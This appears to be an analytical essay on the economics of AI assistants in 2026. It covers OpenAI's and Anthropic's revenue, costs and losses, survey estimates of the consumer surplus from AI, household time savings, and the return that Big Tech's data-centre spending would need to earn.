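Businesses account for most of the difference. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said business sales doubled in the third quarter and now bring in more than half of revenue, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. These sales include employee plans and payments from developers who build OpenAI's models into their own products. If business sales doubled to about $5 billion in the quarter, they accounted for roughly $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase in OpenAI's revenue.

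Advertising is still a small part of the total. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February and said in August that they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That is 2% of $50 billion, or about $1 a year for each non-paying user.

The rest comes from individual subscribers, who are more numerous than in February. If consumers bring in $24 billion of the $50 billion, subscriptions account for about $23 billion of that after advertising is subtracted. OpenAI has not said how many of its 100 million paying users are individuals. If 85 million are, they pay an average of about $23 a month, so the people on expensive plans would slightly more than offset those on the $8 plan.

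OpenAI calculates its annualised revenue from active subscriptions and a projection of product use based on recent use, rather than by adding up a year's sales, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion at a yearly rate. The annualised figure was higher because sales had grown during the quarter.

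Landymore reports that the November figure was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for. Insiders attributed this to customers not spending more and to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2.

Reported revenue also depends on how sales are counted. OpenAI gave investors an annualised revenue figure of $70 billion in September, and the $50 billion figure emerged in October. Axios reported that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that shares in AI companies fell sharply on news of the lower figure.

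### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second. In the first nine months of the year, usage-based payments brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion.

According to Sacra, about 11,900 organisations that each spent at least $100,000 accounted for 74% of revenue over the twelve months to September, paying an average of about $2.2 million each. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of roughly $230 each, slightly less than the price of a year of Claude Pro.

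Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI is not directly comparable. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20. The AI company has revenue of $100 and a cost of $20 under the first method, and revenue of $80 under the second. Its profit is the same, but its revenue is 25% higher under the first method.

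*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that people who use Claude Enterprise for work other than coding cost their employers less than $75 a month each on average. For the adjuster's employer, that would be less than two hours of her pay. Programmers who run agents for much of the day can cost far more. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back because of usage charges.

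Anthropic reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, meaning that its existing customers now spend roughly nine times as much as the same customers did a year earlier. This shows that businesses find the tools worth trying on a large scale, but not that the tools have made their staff more productive.

### Why prices and costs diverge

The price of a subscription is a poor guide to the cost of serving the subscriber. OpenAI spent about $20.9 billion in the third quarter, excluding share-based pay. ChatGPT had just over a billion weekly users in August, so the company spent almost $7 a month per user, including research, and took in about $3.30. Both figures are somewhat too high because they include revenue and costs from serving developers and their customers rather than ChatGPT users. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in far more than the average cost, but more than nine in ten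 users pay nothing.

Flat fees cause a similar mismatch among paying users. If the adjuster gets 16 reports a month from Opus 5.5, she uses 96 cents' worth of tokens at the prices developers pay. A colleague who runs the 50-step agent on 40 claims uses $260 worth. Both would pay $20 on the same plan. Serving the colleague costs the supplier less than $260, because the developers' price includes a profit margin, but it could still cost well over $20.

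Suppliers limit how much each plan allows and sell more expensive plans to people who reach the limit. Claude Enterprise charges for all use on top of the monthly fee, so the employer pays for its heaviest users and has a reason to check whether the extra work is worth the money.

AI assistants are getting cheaper for the same work. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. The company also cancelled a planned price rise for another model, Sonnet 5. OpenAI has made "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

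After a 40% price cut, customers have to buy two-thirds more for revenue to stay the same, and so far they have bought much more than that. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts lowered the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, and with the same amount of use, its revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Rolfes argues that the company's revenue can keep growing as prices fall if use grows faster than the price per token drops. The spread of agents makes this easier because an agent uses more tokens on each task than a chat does.

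Selling more tokens helps a supplier only if each one sells for more than it costs to produce. Galileo Research (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to more than 70% as its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $44 billion. At these margins, the cost of serving $100 of sales fell from $62 to less than $30. This outside estimate is consistent with what Anthropic has since disclosed about its total spending on computing.

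### Where the losses come from

OpenAI is losing a lot of money, while Anthropic is close to breaking even. The adjusted results in the table exclude share-based pay and, for Anthropic, non-cash donations to charity.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | about +$2.5 billion |
| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | −109% | +15% |
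| Operating result without these adjustments | −$13.5 billion | −$0.6 billion |

OpenAI's adjusted loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, but its revenue rose faster. The company lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, compared with $1.50 a quarter earlier.

Adding users on the same terms will increase the loss if it comes from serving them, but can reduce the loss if it comes from research and training new models, because training a model costs the same however many people use it.

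OpenAI has not published a cost breakdown for the quarter. Its total costs were about $20.9 billion, so it would have lost money on serving alone only if serving made up nearly half of that. Galileo Research, citing leaked financial documents reported by the Wall Street Journal, wrote in May that both companies would be near an operating profit without their training costs. It also put OpenAI's projected training costs for 2028 at $121 billion. The evidence available outside the company therefore suggests that most of the loss comes from research and training, but it is second-hand and predates OpenAI's sales growth and price cuts in the third quarter.

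OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. That share illustrates how much of an AI company's spending goes on computing, but it does not separate the computing used to answer users' questions from that used to train new models.

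Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, including computing for research and training. This was 58 cents per dollar of revenue, so the computing used to serve customers cost no more than that. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that at the end of 2025 the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing.

Overall, Anthropic therefore seems to spend less on serving its customers than they pay. The 58 cents figure makes its finances look slightly better than they are, because Anthropic's revenue includes money that its cloud partners keep. The figure also doesn't show that a $20 subscription covers its costs. Subscriptions bring in only a fifth of revenue, so Anthropic could lose money on its heaviest subscribers and make it back from businesses that pay by use.

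The cost of serving a user also depends on how the supplier gets its computing. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation. It had bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and had $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Its prices could have stayed exactly the same and its margin would still have fallen. (Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares.)

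OpenAI could not become profitable simply by ceasing to train new models. Sacra reports that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new model makes one better at a task. A supplier with an ageing model would soon lose some of that work, and OpenAI's sales have stalled after a single disappointing release. Training is therefore more like a running cost than a one-off investment, although a supplier with more revenue can spread the cost of each new model over more customers.

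## What users say AI is worth to them

More than nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing, so revenue is a poor guide to how much they value it. Researchers can instead find out how much they would have to pay people to give up AI.

### The smallest acceptable payment

Suppose the claims adjuster also pays $20 a month for an assistant at home and gets $30 worth of help with meal plans and her son's homework. Her consumer surplus is $10, and her willingness to accept should be the same, because giving up the assistant would also save her the fee. If she got the same help from a free version, she would save nothing by stopping and would want $30 to give it up.

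Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that people's answers already account for whatever they pay. Asking what they would pay for a free service works less well. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) note in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* that people aren't used to paying for such services and may name a very low price in protest.

### From yes-or-no answers to $172 billion

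For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 1,491 American users of generative AI in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked whether people would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one randomly chosen sum ($1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500).

One answer says little, because a person who refuses $20 might want $21 or $2,000. But chance decides who sees which sum, so the share who refuse $20 is an estimate of the share of all users who value AI at more than $20. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to these shares:

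share who keep AI when offered *p* dollars = 1 / [1 + (*p*/*m*)^*b*]

Here *m* is the median value, the sum at which half of users would give up AI, and *b* measures how quickly the share who accept grows as the offer rises. The published results for March 2026 imply that *m* is about $11.50 and *b* about 0.41. On that curve, 44% of users would refuse $20 to give up AI.

The area under the curve is the mean value users place on AI. A person who values AI at $30 refuses every offer below $30, which adds $30 to the total that the researchers average over all users. They measured the area up to their highest offer, $500, and got a mean of $124.50 a month.

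The rest is multiplication. The researchers took the number of users to be 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64, or about 115 million:

$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

For July 2025, the mean was $98 and there were 98.8 million users, which gives $116 billion. Both totals leave out users over 64.

*The consumer surplus from AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) reports an earlier, widely quoted estimate of the surplus, $97 billion for 2024. That estimate uses the same mean of $98 but only 82.3 million users, so the apparent growth from $97 billion to $116 billion reflects a different count of users, not a change in how much they value AI.

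In July 2026 a third survey put the total at $183 billion. Nguyen reports that the value per user had fallen slightly since March and that new users accounted for the growth. If each user valued AI at no more than $124.50, there must have been more than 122 million users.

### Why the mean is so far above the median

The mean value that users placed on AI in March 2026 was about 11 times the median, because a minority of users value it very highly. For example, if five people valued AI at $1, $4, $11, $109 and $500, the median would be $11 and the mean would be $125, which is close to the actual result.

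stevenc81 (2026), in *What AI is actually worth*, a post on a personal blog, points out that using the median would cut the total from $172 billion to $16 billion. The median is a better description of a typical user, but it gives the wrong total. The five people in the example value AI at $625 altogether, while five times the median is only $55.

Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, tabulates the demand curve from an earlier survey. He dates it to the end of 2024, but its mean of $98 and median of just over $3 match the July 2025 results. The last column shows what a single supplier of all AI tools could collect if everyone who refused a sum would pay that sum instead.

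| Monthly sum | Users who would keep AI | Revenue per 100 users at that price |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $56 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $152 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $326 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $842 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $1,562 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $4,125 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $4,880 |

Based on these answers, a flat price of $20 would drive away 58 of every 100 users, and a price of $55 would drive away 72. A supplier with no rivals would still earn the most by charging $400 and keeping only 12 users, but no real supplier could do this because its customers would move to a rival.

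stevenc81 argues that the survey must be wrong, since people who valued ChatGPT at $124.50 a month would not turn down a $20 subscription, as most users do. But the typical user's value was $11.40, which is less than $20. Even people with much higher values may have no reason to subscribe, because they already have a free version. If the adjuster gets $30 worth of help from the free version and would get $40 worth from the paid one, the upgrade is worth only $10 to her.

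### How reliable the estimate is

The mean depends heavily on the few people who value AI most. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area under the curve of about $98, half of it between $150 and $400. In March 2026, 12% of people offered $500 refused it, which is only about 33 people if the seven offers went to equal numbers. The fitted curve implies that almost 18% would refuse $500, so it may overstate the mean.

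Some people may refuse any sum because they distrust the offer or dislike being bought off. Each 1% of users who do so can add as much as $5 to the monthly mean and $7 billion to the yearly total. But the $500 limit makes the estimate too low for people with a real need. A programmer who would want $5,000 to work without AI for a month is counted as wanting $500.

The limit may also affect the trend. The highest offer in Collis's table is $400, compared with $500 in March 2026. If the first mean also stops at $400, the higher limit alone accounts for about $18 of the $26.50 increase between the two surveys. The median does not depend on the limit, however, and it rose from about $3.40 to $11.40, so typical users probably did come to value AI more. (The paper also gives the earlier median as $2.27 in one place.)

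Nobody in these surveys received any money or gave up AI. In their 2019 study of Facebook, by contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acted on the choices of one in every 200 participants and checked that those who took the money stayed off the site for a month. The median user wanted about $48 to stay off for that long in 2016 and $38 in 2017. *How much is social media worth?* reports that other researchers have used auctions in which people bid the payment they would need to leave Facebook. The winner's payment depends on another person's bid, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

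Collis reports that people asked for 3.5 times as much to give up Facebook when the payments were real as when they were hypothetical, although one might expect the opposite. People may underestimate how hard it is to do without a service until they actually have to. Whether the same is true of AI is unknown.

Other results from this method are hard to take literally. In a 2017 survey that used hypothetical choices, the median American wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year. For 200 million people, that would come to about $3.5 trillion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the answer may be so high because many people need search for their jobs. It also shows that such answers can far exceed what people would pay.

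stevenc81 would divide the AI estimate by about seven, because that is the average ratio in a review of studies comparing what people want for giving something up with what they would pay for it. This would reduce the total to about $24 billion. But the ratio varies between products, and nobody has measured it for AI assistants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue that the payment people would accept is the right measure for something they already have.

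The sample is another reason to doubt the total. Respondents came from Prolific, which recruits people for paid surveys, and they matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity but not necessarily in enthusiasm for AI. About a quarter had a paid subscription, including subscriptions their employers paid for, and 44% used AI regularly. The median value regular users placed on AI was $36.90 higher than the median for infrequent users, so a sample with too many regular users would overstate the total. But people who do online surveys for small sums may also accept low offers more readily, which would have the opposite effect.

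### Substitutes and use at work

The question is about losing every AI tool at once. If only ChatGPT disappeared, most users could switch to Gemini or Claude and would lose much less. The average respondent already used 2.6 tools. The $172 billion therefore estimates what AI as a whole is worth to users, and adding up separate valuations of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would give a different total.

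In a study of European students by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, because friends, family and classmates all used it to keep in touch. The median was 18 cents for Skype and zero for Twitter. An AI assistant is easier to replace than WhatsApp because its usefulness doesn't depend on the user's friends using it too.

stevenc81 proposes halving the estimate because people could fall back on search engines and Wikipedia. But the survey does not take these away, so respondents could already allow for them. The researchers see a problem in the other direction, since people may not think of the AI inside search results and customer-service chats when they answer.

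Almost half of respondents used AI for work, and the median value they placed on it was about $9 higher than that of other users. Their answers should include the benefits they keep from using AI at work, such as higher pay or an easier day, but not the benefits that go to their employers. Adding the surplus to an estimate of AI's effect on GDP would count some gains twice.

### A comparison with current revenue

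Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion surplus with $14.2 billion of worldwide revenue, a ratio of about 12 to 1. The revenue figure is the research firm Gartner's July 2025 forecast for that year, and sales have grown a great deal since then.

At current rates, OpenAI takes in about $50 billion a year and Anthropic about $68 billion (four times its third-quarter revenue). A surplus of $183 billion is about one and a half times their combined $118 billion, but this comparison makes the surplus look too small relative to revenue. Most of the revenue comes from businesses, whose benefits the survey leaves out, and much of it comes from outside the United States. stevenc81 makes the same mismatched comparison between a reduced surplus of $25 billion and revenue of $80 billion to $100 billion.

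Revenue from consumers is a better comparison. OpenAI earns under $25 billion a year from them, less than half of its revenue. Anthropic earns about $9 billion from subscriptions, including those bought by businesses. The total is at most $34 billion worldwide, and the American surplus is more than five times as large. If Americans account for half of that revenue, the surplus is about 11 times their share. Including Google's and Microsoft's sales of AI to consumers would lower both ratios.

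Consumers would still receive more than they pay if the true surplus were half the published figure. If it were a fifth, or about $37 billion, it would roughly equal this upper limit on what consumers worldwide pay the two companies.

### Time saved at home

Productivity statistics leave out most unpaid work. If the adjuster uses AI to fill in her tax return in 20 minutes instead of an hour, neither national output nor paid hours change. If she would otherwise have paid an adviser $100, GDP falls by $100, even though she is better off.

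Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, looked for such gains in browsing records from American home computers for 2021 to 2024. They used an AI model to sort websites by whether people mainly visit them for productive tasks, such as studying, shopping and job hunting, or for leisure, such as social media and games.

Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT to write applications and also spend more time on job sites, without one causing the other. To avoid such selection effects, the researchers measured how much time each household had spent in 2021 on sites that a chatbot could largely replace, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. By the end of 2024, 20% of the third of households that had spent the most time on these sites had tried ChatGPT, compared with 12% of the third that had spent the least.

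They then compared browsing in 2022 and 2024 for about 43,000 households. Households with substantially higher exposure (by one standard deviation) were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT. Their leisure browsing grew about 4% more than other households', but their productive browsing did not grow any more. If ChatGPT caused the whole difference, it came from only a few extra users in every 100 households. On that basis, the researchers calculate that taking up ChatGPT multiplied a household's leisure browsing by about 4.5 and left its productive browsing unchanged.

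People mostly used ChatGPT alongside productive tasks. In the half-hours when they visited it, they spent 80% of their browsing time on productive sites, about 25 percentage points more than similar households that never used it. Schubert argues in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* that people who spend more time online normally do more productive browsing and more leisure browsing, so if only their leisure browsing grows, they are probably finishing their other tasks faster.

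To estimate the efficiency gain, Blank and colleagues needed to know how people normally divide extra time online. They used rainy weather, which keeps people indoors, and found that when total browsing rises 10%, productive browsing rises about 9% and leisure browsing about 14%. Productive browsing did not grow as much as this pattern would predict, and from the shortfall they infer an efficiency gain of 76% to 176%. Under other assumptions they consider, the estimate falls to about 1%.

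This gain is too large to be believable. The researchers scale down the published percentages by a factor that reflects how quickly extra chores lose their value. Without that scaling, their preferred assumptions imply that households became at least 30 times as efficient at productive tasks online. A 4.5-fold rise in leisure browsing is also far too large to plausibly result from trying a chatbot.

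Something other than ChatGPT may explain part of the rise. Households that used study sites heavily in 2021 often had children at school, and teenagers who finish school may spend more time on games whether or not they use AI. The researchers control for the broad types of sites each household visited and find no significant difference in trends during 2022, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Their data also omit phones, so some of the apparent changes could come from people moving tasks between devices. The study is stronger evidence that AI frees some time at home than it is for any estimate of the amount.

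The values people report in the Stanford survey already include time saved at home, so the two should not be added together. If people valued an hour of their time at $20, the mean of $124.50 would equal about six hours a month and the median about 34 minutes. Savings at work are similarly uneven. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that workers who had used generative AI in the previous week cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about six hours in a 160-hour month, but roughly half of them saved almost nothing.

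## How much is being spent and what it must earn

Spending on the data centres behind AI assistants has risen quickly. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent $251 billion on long-lived assets in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Fitzgerald puts their planned spending for 2026, as of October, at $720 billion to $740 billion.

| Capital spending (billions of dollars) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (companies' forecasts) |
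|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 84 | 135 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

(The 2024 figures for each company follow from the growth rates that Platformonomics gives, and rounding makes them add up to slightly more than the total.)

By the end of September 2026, the four had spent more than $515 billion, including $210 billion in the third quarter. That leaves more than $200 billion for the last three months of the year. Over the year to September, they had $62 billion of cash left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than its business brought in (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

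The companies have not yet given figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026, although these include energy and inventory for resale.

Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that JPMorgan expects more than $1.1 trillion. Analysts' forecasts implied $920 billion when Goldman Sachs called them too low, according to the Danish investment newsletter Ugebrev.dk. Analysts have underestimated spending before. In late 2025 they expected $527 billion for 2026, according to Goldman Sachs, nearly $200 billion less than the companies now plan.

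### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of spending in 2026 range from JPMorgan's $650 billion to about $800 billion, partly because companies define capital spending differently. Alphabet counts only cash payments, according to a review of company filings with the US stock-market regulator by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth. Microsoft also counts equipment it has received but not yet paid for, and the full value of new finance leases, under which a company uses equipment for most of its life and pays in instalments. Meta counts the instalments as it pays them, according to its results (Meta, 2026). One of the highest estimates, nearly $800 billion, includes customers' prepayments as well as finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

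Spending by the four companies and the software company Oracle grew by 72% a year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which applied the same definition of spending to all five companies' filings. At that rate, spending doubles about every 15 months.

The totals also leave out some data centres that the companies will use. Meta owns only 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. It will record the rent as a running cost, so most of the $41 billion may never count as Meta's capital spending.

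### What the money buys

Most of the money goes on computing equipment. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, about three-quarters of it on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (Lu, 2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Microsoft also opened 24 data centres. Some of the spending reflects higher memory and storage prices, so spending can rise faster than the amount of equipment.

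*Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), gives typical costs for each part. An advanced AI chip costs about $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3,000 watts. Cooling and other overheads add a fifth to the power draw. A data centre costs $15 million per megawatt, so the chip's share is roughly $50,000. Supplying it with new power costs about $9,000 more. The chip and server therefore make up a little under 60% of the total.

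The companies don't disclose how much of this spending is for AI, let alone for AI assistants. Amazon spent nearly $40 billion in 2025 outside its cloud division, on things like warehouses, delivery vehicles and satellites. Alphabet's total covers search and YouTube, which made it the biggest spender of the four even before the AI boom. Meta uses AI to choose advertisements and has its own model, Muse, which it says is expensive to run. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

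Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) separates AI from other spending by subtracting each large American company's 2022 spending, on the view that nearly all of the increase since then has gone to AI. The consulting firm Bain says spending has grown fivefold since 2023, to $780 billion, which implies about $156 billion in 2023. If 2022 spending was similar, the method would attribute almost four-fifths of the $720 billion to AI.

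That share is probably too high, because Amazon and Microsoft would have added ordinary cloud capacity since 2022 even without AI. AI and ordinary cloud capacity are also hard to separate. Amazon says that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of its other computing and storage, so some of the return on AI chips may come from those sales.

Goldman's wider estimate, which includes other companies and countries, is $1 trillion for 2026, of which $581 billion is in the United States. It covers all kinds of AI, and a large part of the equipment may be used for training, for example, rather than answering users' questions.

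### The return on one year's spending

Suppose the four companies spend $720 billion in 2026, that everything they buy lasts five years and is then worthless, and that investors want a return of 10% a year on whatever they have not yet got back. The yearly sum they need is like the instalment on a loan:

yearly sum = investment × *r* / [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*]

Here *r* is the return and *n* is the number of years. With a return of 0.10 over five years, the fraction is 0.264 and the yearly sum is about $190 billion. The table shows the amounts in billions of dollars.

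| Year | Not yet recovered at start | 10% return on that amount | Investment recovered | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 72 | 118 | 190 |
| 2 | 602 | 60 | 130 | 190 |
| 3 | 472 | 47 | 143 | 190 |
| 4 | 330 | 33 | 157 | 190 |
| 5 | 173 | 17 | 173 | 190 |

The $190 billion must be left over after the companies pay for electricity, staff, repairs and other running costs. If these costs take half of sales, the companies need sales of $380 billion a year.

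If a billion users paid the full $190 billion a year, with nothing from advertisers or cloud customers, each would pay about $16 a month. That is nearly five times what OpenAI now takes in per ChatGPT user.

The $16 a month covers only one year's purchases. On the same assumptions, the companies must earn another $110 billion a year to cover the $416 billion they spent in 2025, and $66 billion a year to cover the $251 billion they spent in 2024. Covering all three years takes about $366 billion a year, or $30 a month from each of the billion users. If the companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, they must earn another $264 billion a year, which brings the monthly figure to more than $52.

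If spending instead stayed at $720 billion a year, the required revenue would level off after five years at about $950 billion a year, or $79 a month per user, because each new year of spending would replace an older one that no longer had to be recovered. The $16 figure is correct for one year of spending but far too low for a permanent industry of this size.

### How long the assets last

The yearly sum depends more on the five-year life than on the 10% return. Requiring a 15% return would raise it from $190 billion to about $215 billion, while cutting the life to three years would raise it to $290 billion. The last two rows of the table apply Alphabet's recent split of 65% servers and networking and 35% data centres to all four companies.

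| Life of what the $720 billion buys | Needed each year after running costs |
|---|---|
| Three years | $290 billion |
| Five years | $190 billion |
| Ten years | $117 billion |
| Servers six years, buildings 20 | $137 billion |
| Servers three years, buildings 20 | $218 billion |

Depreciating everything over five years gives a higher annual expense than the companies' own accounting does, but a lower one than if servers became obsolete in three years.

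Lee and Greenbaum consider the life of chips the most important assumption in estimates of how much AI infrastructure will cost. They put it at four to six years. The main reason to expect a shorter life is that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, brings out a much better design every year. An old chip may still work but use so much electricity and space for each answer that it is worth replacing.

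However, plenty of AI work doesn't need the newest chip. The prices companies still pay to rent Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips suggest useful lives of five or six years or more. Lee and Greenbaum note that these prices could reflect lasting value or just the current shortage, and it won't be possible to tell which from rental prices until the shortage ends.

Buildings may not last as long as accountants assume either. Some data centres designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft nevertheless lengthened the assumed lives of its data centres in July. This spreads the cost over more years, which raises reported profit in the near term but does not make the buildings useful for longer.

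Equipment can also lose earning power gradually. If income from the $720 billion of assets fell by 20% a year as newer chips pushed prices down, the assets would have to bring in about $271 billion in the first year, because they would bring in only $111 billion in the fifth. Lee and Greenbaum describe long waits for power connections, transformers and specialised workers, which can delay income. If all the assets stood idle for a year before starting their five years of service, the required income would rise by 10%, to $209 billion a year.

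### JPMorgan's $35 from every iPhone user

The most quoted calculation comes from JPMorgan, which manages investors' money and helps companies borrow, including for data centres. Its researchers estimated in November 2025 that a 10% return on current AI investments could require $650 billion of revenue a year. J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the bank's fund-management arm, repeated the figure in January 2026 and called it feasible but "a high bar". (JPMorgan's forecast of $650 billion for capital spending in 2026 is a separate number that happens to be the same.)

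The researchers also expressed the sum as $35 a month from every iPhone user, which implies about 1.5 billion users. This illustrates the size of the sum, but iPhone users have no special role in paying for AI, and the monthly figure depends heavily on who is assumed to pay. Divided among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, $650 billion a year comes to $45 a month each. If businesses paid half, each iPhone user's share would fall to $17.50.

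The $650 billion figure depends mainly on how much investment J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted, how long it lasts and what it costs to run. The firm doesn't spell out these assumptions. Revenue of $650 billion a year would give a 10% return on about $4 trillion if the investment lasted ten years and cost nothing to run. If it lasted five years and running costs took half of revenue, the same revenue would give that return on only $1.2 trillion, less than the four companies' spending from 2024 to 2026.

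OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $118 billion a year at current rates, less than a fifth of the required $650 billion. But cloud companies' AI revenue and any improvement in advertising would also count towards that total. JPMorgan has since raised its forecast of worldwide AI investment up to 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. If required revenue rose in proportion, it would now be about $700 billion.

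### PIMCO's 4.9 billion users

In 2025 the fund manager PIMCO estimated how many people the industry was building for. It started with $200 billion of spending on servers, which buys about 571,000 of them at $350,000 each. If each server can handle 2,000 tokens a second and is busy half the time, together they process about 49 trillion tokens a day. PIMCO concluded that this was enough for 4.9 billion monthly users with "typical consumer usage".

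Dividing the tokens by the users gives about 10,000 tokens, or 7,500 words, per user per day. That is more than enough for someone who asks a few questions a day but too little for someone who uses agents. An agent that writes 25,000 tokens while investigating one insurance claim would use two and a half days' worth, not counting the much larger number of tokens it reads. PIMCO acknowledges that slightly different assumptions give from 2 billion to 8 billion users, and that agents and other software might account for much of the demand.

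If PIMCO's capacity estimate were right and every user paid the standard subscription price of $20 a month, 4.9 billion users would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year. The servers have to earn much less than that. To return 10% a year over a five-year life, $200 billion of servers would need to earn $53 billion a year after running costs, or 90 cents a month from each user. Buildings, electricity, staff and the training of new models would add a good deal, but seem unlikely to raise the figure 22-fold to $20.

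The $1.2 trillion figure therefore depends mainly on the assumed price, which most ChatGPT users don't pay. At an average of $3 a month, the same users would bring in about $176 billion.

PIMCO calculates that if AI did nothing except replace labour, and all of the $1.2 trillion in revenue came out of wages, workers' share of US national income would have to fall by four percentage points. That share fell by five points between 2000 and 2010, when competition from China and the outsourcing of manufacturing reshaped the American job market.

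This comparison sets revenue from users worldwide against income in one country. PIMCO's 4.9 billion users are 14 times the population of the United States, so foreign customers would have to supply much of the money. Wages are also only one possible source. Firms could pay for AI out of extra output or by spending less on other software, and households could pay out of the consumer surplus they now get for nothing. PIMCO similarly argues that investors must be counting on AI to create new products and ideas as well as to save labour.

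### Bain's $6 trillion

The consulting firm Bain produced the largest of these figures. It expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031, according to *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026). Bain assumes that capital spending equals about 25% of revenue, so the industry would need $6 trillion a year. It thinks the present consumer and business markets could be worth up to $1.8 trillion by then, so at least $4.2 trillion would have to come from elsewhere.

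The 25% determines the result. The table keeps Bain's $1.5 trillion of spending and its $1.8 trillion market, and changes only the ratio.

| Capital spending as a share of revenue | Revenue needed | Shortfall against $1.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (Bain's assumption) | $6.0 trillion | $4.2 trillion |
| 39% (Microsoft in 2025) | $3.8 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| 50% | $3.0 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
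| 75% (Amazon's cloud division in 2025, approximately) | $2.0 trillion | $0.2 trillion |

Microsoft's ratio has since risen to 49%, based on revenue of $92.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Today's ratios don't show whether the spending is sustainable, because that depends on whether the equipment the companies are buying now brings in the sales they hope to make later.

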